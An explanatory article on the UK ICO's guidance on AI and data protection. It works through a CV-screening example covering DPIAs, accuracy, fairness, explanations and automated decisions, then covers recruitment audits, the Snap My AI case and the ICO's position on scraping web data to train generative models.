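# The UK Information Commissioner's Office guidance on AI and data protection, and its consultation on generative AI

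## What has the ICO published on AI, and what legal force does it have?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. It advises organisations on how they may use information about people, audits them, investigates complaints and can fine those that break the law. Since 2020 it has published a series of texts on how data protection law applies to artificial intelligence. The early ones deal mainly with systems that score or classify people. From 2023 the ICO also covered generative models, which produce text, images and other content.

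None of these texts is itself law. The law is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), a European regulation that the UK kept, with changes, after leaving the EU, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements it. The ICO's texts explain how it interprets both and give advice on good practice. Since May 2026 the ICO has also had a duty to write a statutory code of practice on AI, which will carry more weight, but as of early December 2026 it has not published a draft.

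### Data protection in one example

Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 applications for 50 jobs. It licenses software from a supplier whose model gives every CV a score, and its recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring CVs. The supplier trained the model on records of past applicants and whether employers hired them.

Nearly everything in this arrangement involves personal data, which the *Data Protection Act 2018* defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual. The CVs and the scores qualify because they are information about applicants. The old hiring records also qualify if anyone can still work out whom they concern. Information is still personal data when it is public, such as a profile that an applicant posted online. Data on sensitive matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, including a disability mentioned in a CV, is "special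 category data", and using it requires an extra legal condition under article 9 of the UK GDPR.

Anyone who uses personal data must follow a set of principles. The use must be lawful, fair and transparent, so the retailer has to tell applicants that a model scores them. Under purpose limitation, organisations must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways, so the retailer cannot freely use a CV sent in for a warehouse job in a marketing campaign. Data minimisation limits the retailer to the data it needs for the purpose, and storage limitation lets it keep that data only for as long as it needs it. The accuracy principle concerns the personal data itself, not "statistical accuracy", the ICO's term for how often an AI system's outputs are correct. The retailer must also keep the data secure and, under the accountability principle, be able to show that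 it has done all of this.

Under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, an organisation may use personal data only if it has one of the listed grounds, each known as a lawful basis. Consent is the best known, but it suits recruitment badly because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The retailer would more likely rely on legitimate interests. That basis requires a real purpose (filling the vacancies) and a use of data that is necessary for it, and the applicants' rights and interests must not override that purpose. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added another basis, "recognised legitimate interests", for a short list of purposes that includes responding to emergencies and detecting crime but not screening job applicants.

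Duties depend on an organisation's role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, joint controllers decide together, and a processor uses the data only on a controller's behalf. The retailer is a controller. The supplier is a processor while it scores CVs on the retailer's instructions, but if it keeps the CVs to improve the product it sells to others, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. According to the ICO's 2020 guidance, the labels in a contract do not determine an organisation's role. Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection* connected this point to a dispute, then ongoing, over whether the data company Palantir was only a processor for the National Health Service. The terms "developer", for the organisation that trains a model, and "deployer", for the one that puts it to use, do not determine the role either, since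 both kinds of organisation can be controllers.

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This is a written account of what the controller plans to do, why it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce those risks. The retailer's DPIA would include the risk that a model trained on past hiring has learned to mark down women with career breaks. In *About this guidance*, the introduction to its main AI guidance, the ICO warns that an organisation may have to stop a planned AI system if it cannot mitigate the risks sufficiently.

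### From big data to generative AI

The ICO published its first long report on AI, which also covered big data and machine learning, in 2014 and updated it in 2017. In 2018 it began work on a framework its own inspectors could use to audit AI systems. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, spent two years on the research and consultation with the ICO's AI team. The framework has three outputs: procedures for the ICO's auditors and investigators, guidance for organisations, and a toolkit for organisations auditing their own systems. An ICO audit may include on-site tests and interviews, and in some cases the inspectors recover and analyse the AI system.

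The ICO then published two pieces of guidance in 2020. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, came out in May. It covers what to tell people about a decision that an AI system made or informed; in the example, this is what a rejected applicant should learn about the score. The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (the "core guidance") came out on 30 July. This is the guidance the ICO had promised as part of its auditing project, and its 80 pages are written for compliance staff and the engineers who build the systems.

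On 15 March 2023 the ICO issued an expanded version of the guidance. It explained in *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) that UK industry had asked it to clarify the requirements for fairness. The ICO rearranged the text around the data protection principles and added chapters on transparency and fairness. A new annex covers fairness at each stage of an AI system's life, from first formulating the problem to decommissioning. Much of the rest was older material under new headings.

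The core guidance concentrates on machine learning that makes classifications or predictions, so it fits a CV-scoring model better than a chatbot. Generative models raised different questions, such as whether a developer may gather personal data from across the web for training. The ICO first responded in April 2023 with a short post asking developers and users of generative AI eight questions, including what their lawful basis was, whether they were controllers and whether they had prepared a DPIA. Between January and September 2024 it ran five calls for evidence, which covered in turn the lawful basis for web scraping, purpose limitation, the accuracy of outputs, people's rights over their data, and the division of responsibility between developers and deployers. Each set out the ICO's provisional analysis and invited challenges to it. In its consultation response of December 2024, the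 ICO kept three of the five positions and revised two.

### What "not a statutory code" means

The introduction to the core guidance states that it "is not a statutory code." The ICO uses "must" for what it takes the law to require and "should" for what it considers good practice but not essential for compliance. An organisation can therefore ignore a "should" without penalty if it complies with the law some other way. Ignoring a "must" may well lead to a penalty, but for breaching the UK GDPR rather than for disregarding the guidance. Such fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

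If the retailer thinks the ICO has misread the law, it can argue this before a tribunal, which is free to agree. Few organisations will want to, because the ICO both wrote the guidance and decides whom to investigate, and it states that its auditors work from the same text. The guidance therefore has more influence in practice than its formal status suggests.

A statutory code carries more legal weight. Under section 127 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, such a code is admissible in evidence, and a court or tribunal must take into account any provision of it that was in force at the relevant time and appears relevant to the question before it. The ICO must do the same when carrying out its functions. However, failing to follow a code does not in itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings. Statutory codes already exist for data sharing and for online services that children use.

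Suppose a rejected applicant sues the retailer, and an ICO text recommends keeping records of how often recruiters overrule the model. The judge can choose whether to consider the recommendation if it appears only in guidance, but must consider it if it appears in a statutory code. Even then, the judge may conclude that the retailer met its legal duties without such records.

Accounts of the coming AI code's legal force differ. Ian Murray, then minister for digital government and data, wrote to a House of Commons committee in April 2026 that ICO codes are "authoritative, non-binding guidance" and do not in themselves introduce new policies or legislation (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter considers a code "a materially different order of obligation". Murray's description is more accurate for businesses,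 whose obligations do not change, but the firm is right that a code has more force for judges and the regulator, who do acquire a duty. The firm's prediction that the ICO will use the code as its benchmark for good practice also seems likely to be right.

### The 2025 Act and the new regulator

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, has since changed the law underlying the guidance. It amends the UK GDPR and the 2018 Act but does not replace them. Parts of it came into force on 20 August 2025, including a duty on the ICO to have regard to innovation and competition, where relevant, alongside its main objective of protecting personal data and promoting public trust. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought most of the data protection changes into force on 5 February 2026. They include new rules on automated decision-making,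 meaning decisions made about people by machine without meaningful human involvement.

The ICO has not updated its older AI guidance to reflect the Act. After the Act passed, the ICO placed a notice on the core guidance warning that it was under review and might change. In the notice on the guidance's introductory page, the ICO now states only that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force. The text below still includes advice from the time of Brexit on how to read references to the GDPR. The ICO also based part of its 2023 fairness chapter on article 22 of the UK GDPR, the provision on automated decisions that the Act has replaced. The Act keeps the basic concepts in the retailer example, so much of the guidance is still usable, but anyone relying on it for automated decisions needs to check it against the new law.

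The Act also replaced the ICO with a new body, the Information Commission. The ICO was a "corporation sole", meaning that all its powers belonged to one person, the Information Commissioner. On 30 September 2026 those powers passed to the Commission, whose executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions. The regulator's role and powers are the same, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the sponsoring government department. The new body publishes under the name "Information Commission's Office", which keeps the initials ICO.

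When the new body took over, the last Commissioner had already resigned after an independent investigation upheld multiple allegations about his conduct. The body began work under an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, while the government was still recruiting a chair. On 26 November, the government launched a wider review of how the organisation runs itself, the Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament (Nandy (2026), in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). Seven non-executive members who joined in September now share responsibility for the AI code.

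### The statutory code and its timetable

The 2025 Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations requiring the ICO to prepare a code on a particular kind of data processing. Ministers made such regulations for AI on 16 April 2026 and laid them before Parliament on 21 April, and they came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code must give guidance on good practice in processing personal data when developing and using AI and automated decision-making, and it must cover children's data. The regulations do not define AI because, according to Murray's letter, there is no agreed definition and the government wanted to leave the ICO discretion over what to include. The ICO also gave no legal definition in its core guidance, on the ground that data protection law does not use the term.

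Between the duty and a finished code lie several steps:

- The ICO must consult the Secretary of State, and such trade associations, members of the public and their representatives as it thinks appropriate.
- It must publish a draft and appoint a panel of experts and of people whom the code is likely to affect. The 2026 regulations keep national security outside the panel's remit.
- It must publish the panel's report or a summary, explain any recommended change it rejects, and publish an assessment of the code's likely effects.
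- The Secretary of State then lays the final version before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to block it.

The code's expected publication date has slipped. In February 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May said the timing was unclear, and that the ICO was already late with a consultation on separate guidance about automated decision-making and profiling, which it had promised for the end of 2025. That consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026. While it was open, Slaughter and May still expected the code within the year, according to its article *New ICO guidance on ADM*. By August, Arnold & Porter was telling clients to expect the final automated decision-making guidance that summer and the code in 2027.

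The ICO gave no date in the plan it sent to the government on 29 May, which two ministers had requested in January. In it, the ICO (2026) named three areas of work for 2026/27: the code, dedicated guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), and support for consumers as AI becomes more personalised. A new AI strategy was to follow "in the coming months". Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* reports that the consumer work includes a how-to guide in the style of the Green Cross Code, the rules that British children learn for crossing the road.

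The ICO has started work on the agentic part of the code. On 8 October it opened a 37-page call for evidence on AI agents, with responses due by 20 November, and said the answers would inform the code. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO also listed the guidance it was building on, including the core guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* and its work on generative AI. The ICO evidently still regards those texts as current.

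The final automated decision-making guidance had not appeared by the end of the summer. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the ICO's AI and automated decision-making guidance as "forthcoming", and the ICO expected the report's findings to feed into the code. Neither the final guidance nor a draft of the code has appeared since. Because the code still has to go through the panel and the parliamentary stage, it can no longer realistically be in force before 2027, and it could be in force that year only if a draft appears fairly soon.

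## What must an organisation do when it builds or uses an AI system?

Until the ICO publishes its statutory code, the core guidance is its fullest account of what it expects from organisations that build or use AI. The retailer that screens 5,000 applicants with a supplier's model has much of the work to do before the first CV arrives.

### The impact assessment

The retailer almost certainly needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The ICO expects the vast majority of AI uses to require one, and an organisation that considers its own use low-risk must still document how it reached that view.

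A DPIA describes what data the retailer will use, where it comes from, how many people the data concerns and at what stage the score affects them. It should also give the model's margin of error and record how far humans are involved, which in this case means that recruiters read only 200 of the 5,000 CVs.

The retailer then has to justify using AI at all. The ICO asks for evidence of a problem and a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible solution to it; the software's availability is not enough. The retailer should show that it considered less risky alternatives, such as a few fixed questions about qualifications, and explain why it rejected them. If the model replaces human screening, the DPIA should document how the retailer might compare their accuracy side by side.

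The retailer gives each risk a score or level based on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be for the people concerned. Some harms are "allocative", as when women lose job opportunities because a model favours men. Others are "representational", as when an image system attaches racist labels to someone's holiday photos. For each risk, the retailer records a measure to address it and the level of risk that remains. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. It should also seek the views of applicants or their representatives, unless it has a good reason not to, and revisit the DPIA when circumstances change.

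### Separate purposes for building and using

The supplier trains the model to sell it, and the retailer uses it to fill vacancies. Because their purposes differ, each company must identify its own lawful basis. A company that does both should usually treat training and use as separate purposes too, because using the model can stop someone getting a job, while training may have no direct effect on the people in the data.

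Some lawful bases are poorly suited to training an AI system. A supplier can rarely claim that it needs an applicant's record to perform a contract with that applicant, because the model would work about as well without any one person's data. The legitimate interests basis leaves the most room to experiment, but the supplier still has to justify each type of data it collects. In the ICO's view, data is not necessary just because it might help a prediction.

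### How accurate is accurate enough?

The ICO requires a model to be statistically accurate enough for its purpose, though not right every time. It warns that the overall percentage of correct answers can mislead. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, and that a model selects 120 people, of whom 80 are suitable. The model is right about 94% of the applicants, but a third of the people it selects are unsuitable, and it misses 20 of the 100 suitable applicants.

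| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Rejected | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 940 people (80 + 860), so its overall accuracy is 94%, but a model that rejected everyone would still be 90% accurate. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are suitable, which is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the model selects, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

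A looser cut-off would normally raise recall and lower precision. Which error to avoid depends on whom each one harms. Interviewing the 40 unsuitable people selected wastes some of their time and the employer's. The 20 suitable people rejected each lose a chance of a job, while an employer with enough good candidates may never notice the mistake.

All these figures also depend on knowing who is "suitable". The supplier's model was trained on records of whom employers hired, so its test results may measure agreement with past employers more than ability to do the job. The model can also become less accurate over time. If the skills a job needs change every two years or so, the ICO advises checking at least that often whether the model needs retraining.

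### Fairness and bias

Data protection law treats the use of personal data as fair if people would reasonably expect it and it has no unjustified adverse effects on them. The ICO states that any use of AI that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle. The Equality Act 2010 also prohibits discrimination, and complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

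Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the invented example are 500 men and 500 women, with 50 suitable people in each group. The model selects 70 men, 45 of them suitable, and 50 women, 35 of them suitable. Recall is 90% for men and 70% for women, a gap that the overall figure of 80% does not show.

Such gaps can have different causes. If the training data contains few women, the model fits the patterns for men better. If past employers turned women down out of prejudice, the model can learn to do the same. Deleting the gender field does not solve the problem, because other details, such as part-time work, can stand in for gender. Developers can rebalance the data, change the training process or adjust the finished model, but the mathematical measures of fairness can conflict, so no model can satisfy all of them at once.

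In 2023, the ICO added material on fairness that distinguishes the legal principle from "algorithmic fairness", the statistical comparison of results between groups. That comparison cannot show whether a job's terms are decent or whether the employer should be using a model at all. In a new annex, the ICO also asks developers to examine what they choose to predict. For the retailer, this means asking whether "someone hired this person" is a fair substitute for "this person can do the job" before anyone tests the model. The update also added advice on DPIAs and on applying a model's inferences about groups to individuals.

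Testing an AI system for bias often requires data that an employer would prefer not to hold. To find out whether a model that scores CVs marks down members of a religion, someone has to know the religion of at least a sample of applicants. Data about religion is special category data, and the ICO points to a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that permits its use for monitoring equality of opportunity. That condition does not allow the employer to use an applicant's religion in the decision about that applicant.

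### Data minimisation, security and what a model can contain

AI developers tend to collect as much data as they can, and more data usually makes a model more accurate. Under the data minimisation principle, though, a developer that can reach sufficient accuracy with fewer details or data about fewer people should do so. The ICO gives the example of a CV tool that works well but needs a great deal of information about each candidate. A buyer that cannot justify collecting so much should either ask the vendor to change the tool or choose another vendor.

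The guidance also covers techniques that reduce the exposure of personal data. Developers can add random noise to records, generate artificial data, or use federated learning, in which several organisations train models on their own data and share only the resulting patterns. None of these removes the risk entirely. For example, shared patterns can still reveal something about individuals.

Copying data between systems and relying on outside software create further security risks. In one of the ICO's scenarios, a recruiter's engineer installs an open-source library with a flaw that lets an attacker run malicious code disguised as training data. Researchers found such a flaw in NumPy, a widely used library, in January 2019.

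Deleting the training records may not remove all the personal data, because a model can contain some of it. A "k-nearest neighbours" model, for example, stores past cases so that it can classify a new case by comparing it with the most similar ones. A supplier that delivers such a model trained on CVs also hands over some of the CVs.

Other models can leak data without storing records in this way. In one attack, researchers sent a facial recognition system many random images and used the names and confidence scores it returned to reconstruct faces from its training data. Human reviewers matched the reconstructions to the right people with 95% accuracy. Another attack reveals only whether a person was in the training data, which is serious if, for example, everyone in it had HIV. Suppliers can limit these risks by withholding confidence scores and watching for suspicious queries, but the ICO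 accepts that suppliers cannot eliminate them.

### People's rights and explanations

Applicants have rights over their data at every stage, including the rights to object and to have data erased. The ICO says the retailer should label scores in its records as statistical guesses, and applicants can ask it to add information that counters a wrong score. The retailer may also need a way for applicants to challenge decisions, even if the model only contributed to them.

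A challenge is hard to make without knowing the reasons for the decision, which is the subject of *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. Its four principles, as set out in SCL's *Explaining AI decision making*, an article on the consultation draft, are to be transparent, be accountable, consider the context and reflect on the system's impact. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of the guidance, separates explanations of how an organisation governs its system from explanations of a particular decision, and lists six types:

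- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data: what data went into the decision and how the organisation used it.
- Fairness: what the organisation does to keep decisions unbiased.
- Safety and performance: how it keeps the system accurate, reliable and secure.
- Impact: how it considers and monitors the effects on individuals and society.

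Few people want all six types of explanation at once. An organisation chooses among them by considering the setting, the effect of the decision, the kind of data, how urgently the person needs the explanation and who will read it. Rationale and responsibility normally take priority, and fairness is an obvious addition in hiring.

The practical part of the guidance (ICO, 2020) sets out six tasks. The organisation first chooses which types of explanation to prioritise. It then collects data with explanation in mind and builds a system from which it can extract reasons. The last three tasks are to translate the system's rationale into understandable reasons, prepare the staff who will use the system, and decide how to present the explanation.

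A letter from the retailer might read as follows, with all details invented:

> A computer program gave your CV 54 points out of 100. Our recruiters read only CVs with 71 points or more, so nobody here has read yours. The program compares skills and experience with those of people whom employers hired for similar jobs. You lost most points because it found no stock-control experience or forklift licence. It did not use your name, age or address. Every three months we check whether it selects men and women at similar rates. If you think it missed something, you can write to our recruitment manager, who will read your CV and can change the decision.

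The emphasis on context came partly from two citizens' juries of 18 people each, which met for five days in 2019. The jurors compared three hypothetical AI systems, ranging from a highly accurate one with no explanation to a less accurate one with a full explanation, in four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. They favoured accuracy in the two medical cases but gave explanation at least as much weight in the other two, partly because a person can learn from the reasons and others can spot bias in them.

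Hubbard (2019), in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, asked on the ICO's behalf whether people should get the same information about a criminal justice decision as about a healthcare one. The answers from citizens' juries suggest that the information should differ. But the juries involved only 36 people considering imaginary systems, so their answers are better evidence for the general point that context matters than for any particular ranking of explanations.

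### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

Before the 2025 Act, article 22 applied to decisions that a machine made alone and that had legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could make them only if they were necessary for a contract, the law authorised them or the person had given explicit consent. The ICO counts a computer's decision to offer someone a job as significant. It considers that, in most cases, human review is meaningful only if it comes after the automated decision and relates to the actual outcome. On that reading, a human decides only on the retailer's 200 shortlisted applicants, not on the other 4,800.

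The 2025 Act replaced article 22 with four new articles:

- Article 22A makes meaningful human involvement the test, and anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.
- Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old one for significant decisions that rely even partly on special category data. They need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest. It also rules out solely automated significant decisions that rely on the new "recognised legitimate interests" basis.
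- Article 22C requires safeguards for all solely automated significant decisions. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and on the safeguards.

The retailer can therefore now rely on ordinary legitimate interests to reject the 4,800 applicants automatically, provided it has the safeguards in place. Under the old rule it would probably have needed their explicit consent. The letter above is closer to being legally required than before, because it tells applicants about the decision and offers them access to a person who can change it.

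The stricter rule could still apply to the retailer if the supplier's model infers health or ethnicity from other details in a CV, because the rejections may then rely partly on special category data. The ICO warned in the core guidance that a model may make such inferences without anyone intending it. The web page for the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* has carried the same review notice as the core guidance.

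### What auditors found in recruitment software

The risk toolkit in the ICO's auditing framework is a spreadsheet that lists the risks at each stage of an AI system's life and suggests practical steps to reduce them.

The ICO's inspectors applied the framework to AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. They reviewed policies and design documents and interviewed staff at companies that develop or provide the tools. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part.

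Many companies tested their tools for accuracy and bias. Several checked for bias by guessing candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The inspectors found this data too unreliable for the purpose, and candidates often did not know it existed. One company let recruiters filter candidates using such guesses. Another had launched its tool assuming it was "at least better than random".

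Some companies wrongly described themselves as processors and tried to leave compliance to their customers. One referred candidates to the recruiters' privacy policies, which referred them back to the company's own. A company that built a database from public profiles promised to keep each profile for one year but restarted the year at every update, so it kept most of them indefinitely. The weakest data protection impact assessment (DPIA) described had questions marked "N/A", listed risks to the company instead of to candidates, and had not been reviewed since 2019 despite significant changes to the tool.

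These audits were consensual, so companies with more to hide may have declined to take part. The ICO also excluded generative AI and biometric tools. The acceptance rate shows that companies agreed to act, but the ICO checked progress afterwards only at those with significant outstanding problems, where it confirmed that work was under way.

The report also shows that the ICO's approach to fairness is difficult to follow in practice. Companies must check for bias, but guesses about people's characteristics are not accurate enough, and reusing the equality data that employers collect from new staff is unlikely to satisfy purpose limitation. The ICO recommends an optional survey after recruitment, which is lawful and more accurate, but people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer it.

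### Snap's chatbot as a test of a DPIA

The ICO's case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, shows how the regulator judges a DPIA. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. About 35% of the subscribers who used it daily in the first weeks were aged 13 to 17. Snap declined to share its DPIA when the ICO asked informally, and the ICO then issued a formal demand.

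Snap had written four versions of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) by the end of May. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that none met the legal requirements. In its view, Snap had not properly described what it did with the data, considered how generative AI changed the processing, assessed the risks of targeting teenagers with marketing, or explained how it would reduce the risks. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) refers to a "worrying failure". The ICO proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate DPIA.

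All four versions also rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high", which would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that the rating was a recording error, that its real assessment was "medium", and that nobody had noticed the mistake as it passed from one version to the next. A senior executive said the same in a signed witness statement. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) notes inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepts it.

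Snap submitted a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023. It described the data flows in much more detail, examined what sensitive information users might tell a chatbot, and matched each risk, including those specific to teenagers, with a measure to reduce it. The ICO found that this version complied and dropped the proposed order in May 2024. It did not assess whether My AI complied with data protection law in other respects.

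Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer at Bird & Bird, argues in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that the decision is instructive for other products too. It is more useful because it shows what the ICO accepts as well as what it rejects. The decision is less convincing as a deterrent. When the ICO (2024) closed the case, it warned companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market, but Snap had run My AI for almost nine months before it had a DPIA that the ICO accepted, and the investigation ended without an enforcement notice.

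## May a developer train a model on personal data scraped from the web?

Snap built My AI on a model that OpenAI had trained, and the ICO's case concerned what Snap did with its own users' data. An earlier question is whether the developer of such a model may use personal data to train it. Much of the training data comes from web scraping, in which software visits a web page, copies its contents and follows its links to more pages. The developer then removes duplicates and leftover code, discards poor-quality text and stores the rest.

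Suppose that in 2014 a woman wrote on a public gardening forum, under her own name, that she had given up digging after a back operation. In 2026 a developer copies her post along with billions of others. The post is personal data, and the remark about the operation is special category data. She does not know the developer has copied it, and none of the developer's staff have read it.

In the ICO's view, a developer may train a model on personal data scraped from the web only if the developer passes the legitimate interests test, which may be difficult. The ICO reached this position through its 2024 consultation on generative AI.

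### Who answered the consultation

The ICO (2024) received responses from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public across the five chapters. Most came from the creative industries, trade bodies, technology companies and law firms. The ICO also held three roundtables, with creative businesses, civil society groups and technology firms, and a workshop with the French regulator, the CNIL. It counted agreement only among people who used its online survey:

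| Chapter | Survey responses | Agreed with the ICO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for web scraping | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Purpose limitation | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Accuracy | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Individual rights | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Controllership | 7 | 5 | 71% |

These samples are too small to show what the industry or the public thinks. One more favourable answer on individual rights would have raised the share from 50% to 67%. The respondents were also self-selected, many had money at stake, and most replied by email and so do not appear in the table. For the chapter on lawful basis, the ICO counted 47 emails and 31 survey responses, which add up to 78, not the 93 it gives as the total.

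The ICO revised its position on lawful basis even though most survey respondents agreed with its original position, and it kept its position on accuracy even though most did not agree with it.

### Why only legitimate interests is left

Article 6 of the UK GDPR listed six lawful bases at the time, and the ICO considers five of them unsuitable for scraping. Respondents from the creative industries often proposed consent, one of the five. The ICO replied that a developer has no direct relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and that they could not have anticipated this use when they posted. They also could not effectively withdraw consent if removing their data meant retraining the model at great expense. The ICO added that consent under data protection law is different from permission under copyright law, and that artists may not be free to refuse a powerful company.

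The other four bases do not apply, for simpler reasons. The woman has no contract with the developer. No law obliges the developer to scrape, and training a model is not necessary to save anyone's life. Some respondents suggested that public bodies could rely on the "public task" basis, but that requires a task set out in law or an official role. Commercial developers have neither, and the ICO thinks public sector developers would be highly unlikely to qualify. Recognised legitimate interests, the basis that the 2025 Act added, does not cover training a commercial model.

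The argument about withdrawing consent also poses a problem for legitimate interests, the basis that the ICO accepts. People can object to processing on this basis, and acting on an objection may require the same expensive retraining. The law gives some support for treating withdrawals and objections differently, because a person can withdraw consent for any reason, while a controller can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. But the developer still needs a way to handle the objections it must accept.

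### Applying the legitimate interests test to scraping

The test starts with the developer's purpose. Technology companies and some law firms pointed to commercial benefits, benefits to society or both, and several respondents argued that any innovation is good for society. Civil society groups and creative businesses said that generative AI also harms people, for example by leaving them unable to exercise their rights. The ICO accepts that even a trivial or controversial interest can count at this stage, but it expects developers to state their interest specifically and give evidence of the benefits, because a vague interest is less likely to outweigh people's rights later in the test.

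Many creative businesses also argued that scraping infringes copyright and is therefore unlawful under data protection law. The ICO agrees that processing that breaches another law also breaches the lawfulness principle, but says it has no power to decide what copyright law allows. If a court found that a developer had infringed copyright, the developer's use of personal data in the copied works could therefore also be unlawful.

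The ICO changed its position most on necessity. In January 2024 it thought that most generative AI training probably needed the volume and kind of data that scraping provides, though it invited other views. Developers agreed, and added that large and varied datasets help models perform well and avoid bias. Creative businesses said that developers could license data from publishers instead. By December the ICO had evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. It concluded that the necessity of scraping "is not a settled issue", and it now expects a developer that scrapes to explain why no other source would do.

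This puts the burden of proof on developers but does not show that they can manage without scraping. Licensed data exists, but there may not be enough of it to train a large model, and the ICO did not estimate how much there is. It also left open how far artificially generated data could fill the gap. Developers still need a lawful basis for using licensed data. A developer that buys the gardening forum's archive still has to justify using the woman's post, although the forum could at least tell her about the sale.

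Finally, the developer must weigh its interests against the rights and interests of the people whose data it uses. The ICO treats scraping for AI training as high-risk because the technology is innovative and the processing is "invisible", meaning that people don't know it is happening. Civil society groups and creative businesses argued that people's loss of control over their data should usually outweigh the developer's interests. Developers said the benefits of generative AI to society should count heavily in their favour. The ICO also asks developers to consider financial harm, such as a fashion model losing work to a digital copy of herself.

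Developers can improve their position with safeguards, but the ICO was not convinced by those that respondents proposed. Some proposals relied on licences and terms of use to control how others use openly available models. The ICO accepts these only if they contain data protection requirements and the developer makes sure users meet them. Respondents also suggested many technical measures, but the ICO did not receive enough verifiable evidence to judge whether they work in practice.

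All sides agreed that transparency is important, and one civil society organisation proposed a registry of AI systems. Article 14 of the UK GDPR generally requires an organisation to inform people whose personal data it obtains from another source, and the ICO found that many developers were not meeting even their basic duties under it. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*, Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, described "a serious lack of transparency". The ICO warned that a developer is likely to fail the balancing test if it tells people too little for them to exercise their rights.

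Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) found no drastic change of direction after the consultation, while Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* warned that poor transparency could lead to enforcement. Skadden is right that the lawful basis is the same, but developers now have to prove that scraping is necessary, whereas before they could cite the ICO's own view that it probably was. In October 2026 the ICO was still asking developers to identify a lawful basis and provide meaningful transparency, according to Poireault's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026).

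### Collecting, training and building are separate purposes

Even with a lawful basis, a developer must comply with purpose limitation. The core guidance already separates building an AI system from using it. For generative AI, the ICO distinguishes three purposes: collecting a store of scraped data, training a model on it, and using the model to build an application such as a bank's customer service assistant.

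Most respondents supported separating development from use because it allows checks at each stage. Technology trade bodies objected that the two form a cycle, for instance when a model keeps learning from its users, but the ICO kept its position. Such a cycle makes the stages harder to separate in practice, though a company that does both at once can still explain why it uses data for each.

An organisation that wants to reuse personal data for training must also assess whether training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. This matters most to companies that already hold a lot of personal data, such as a social network whose users posted photos for their friends. Developers asked the ICO to interpret compatibility broadly to support innovation. Creative businesses responded that people do not expect companies to take their work without payment or acknowledgement.

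The 2025 Act moved the compatibility rules into a new article 8A of the UK GDPR but kept the main factors: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. It also lists types of reuse that automatically count as compatible, including scientific research and detecting crime, but does not list training a commercial model. A developer could argue that its training is scientific research, since the Act's definition includes commercial research, but it would have to show that the work can reasonably be described as scientific.

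The Act also defines the original purpose as the one for which the controller itself collected the data. A developer that scrapes the gardening forum to train a model is therefore not changing its purpose, whatever the woman had in mind when she posted. The developer's main difficulty is the legitimate interests test. The ICO has promised new guidance on purpose limitation, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*.

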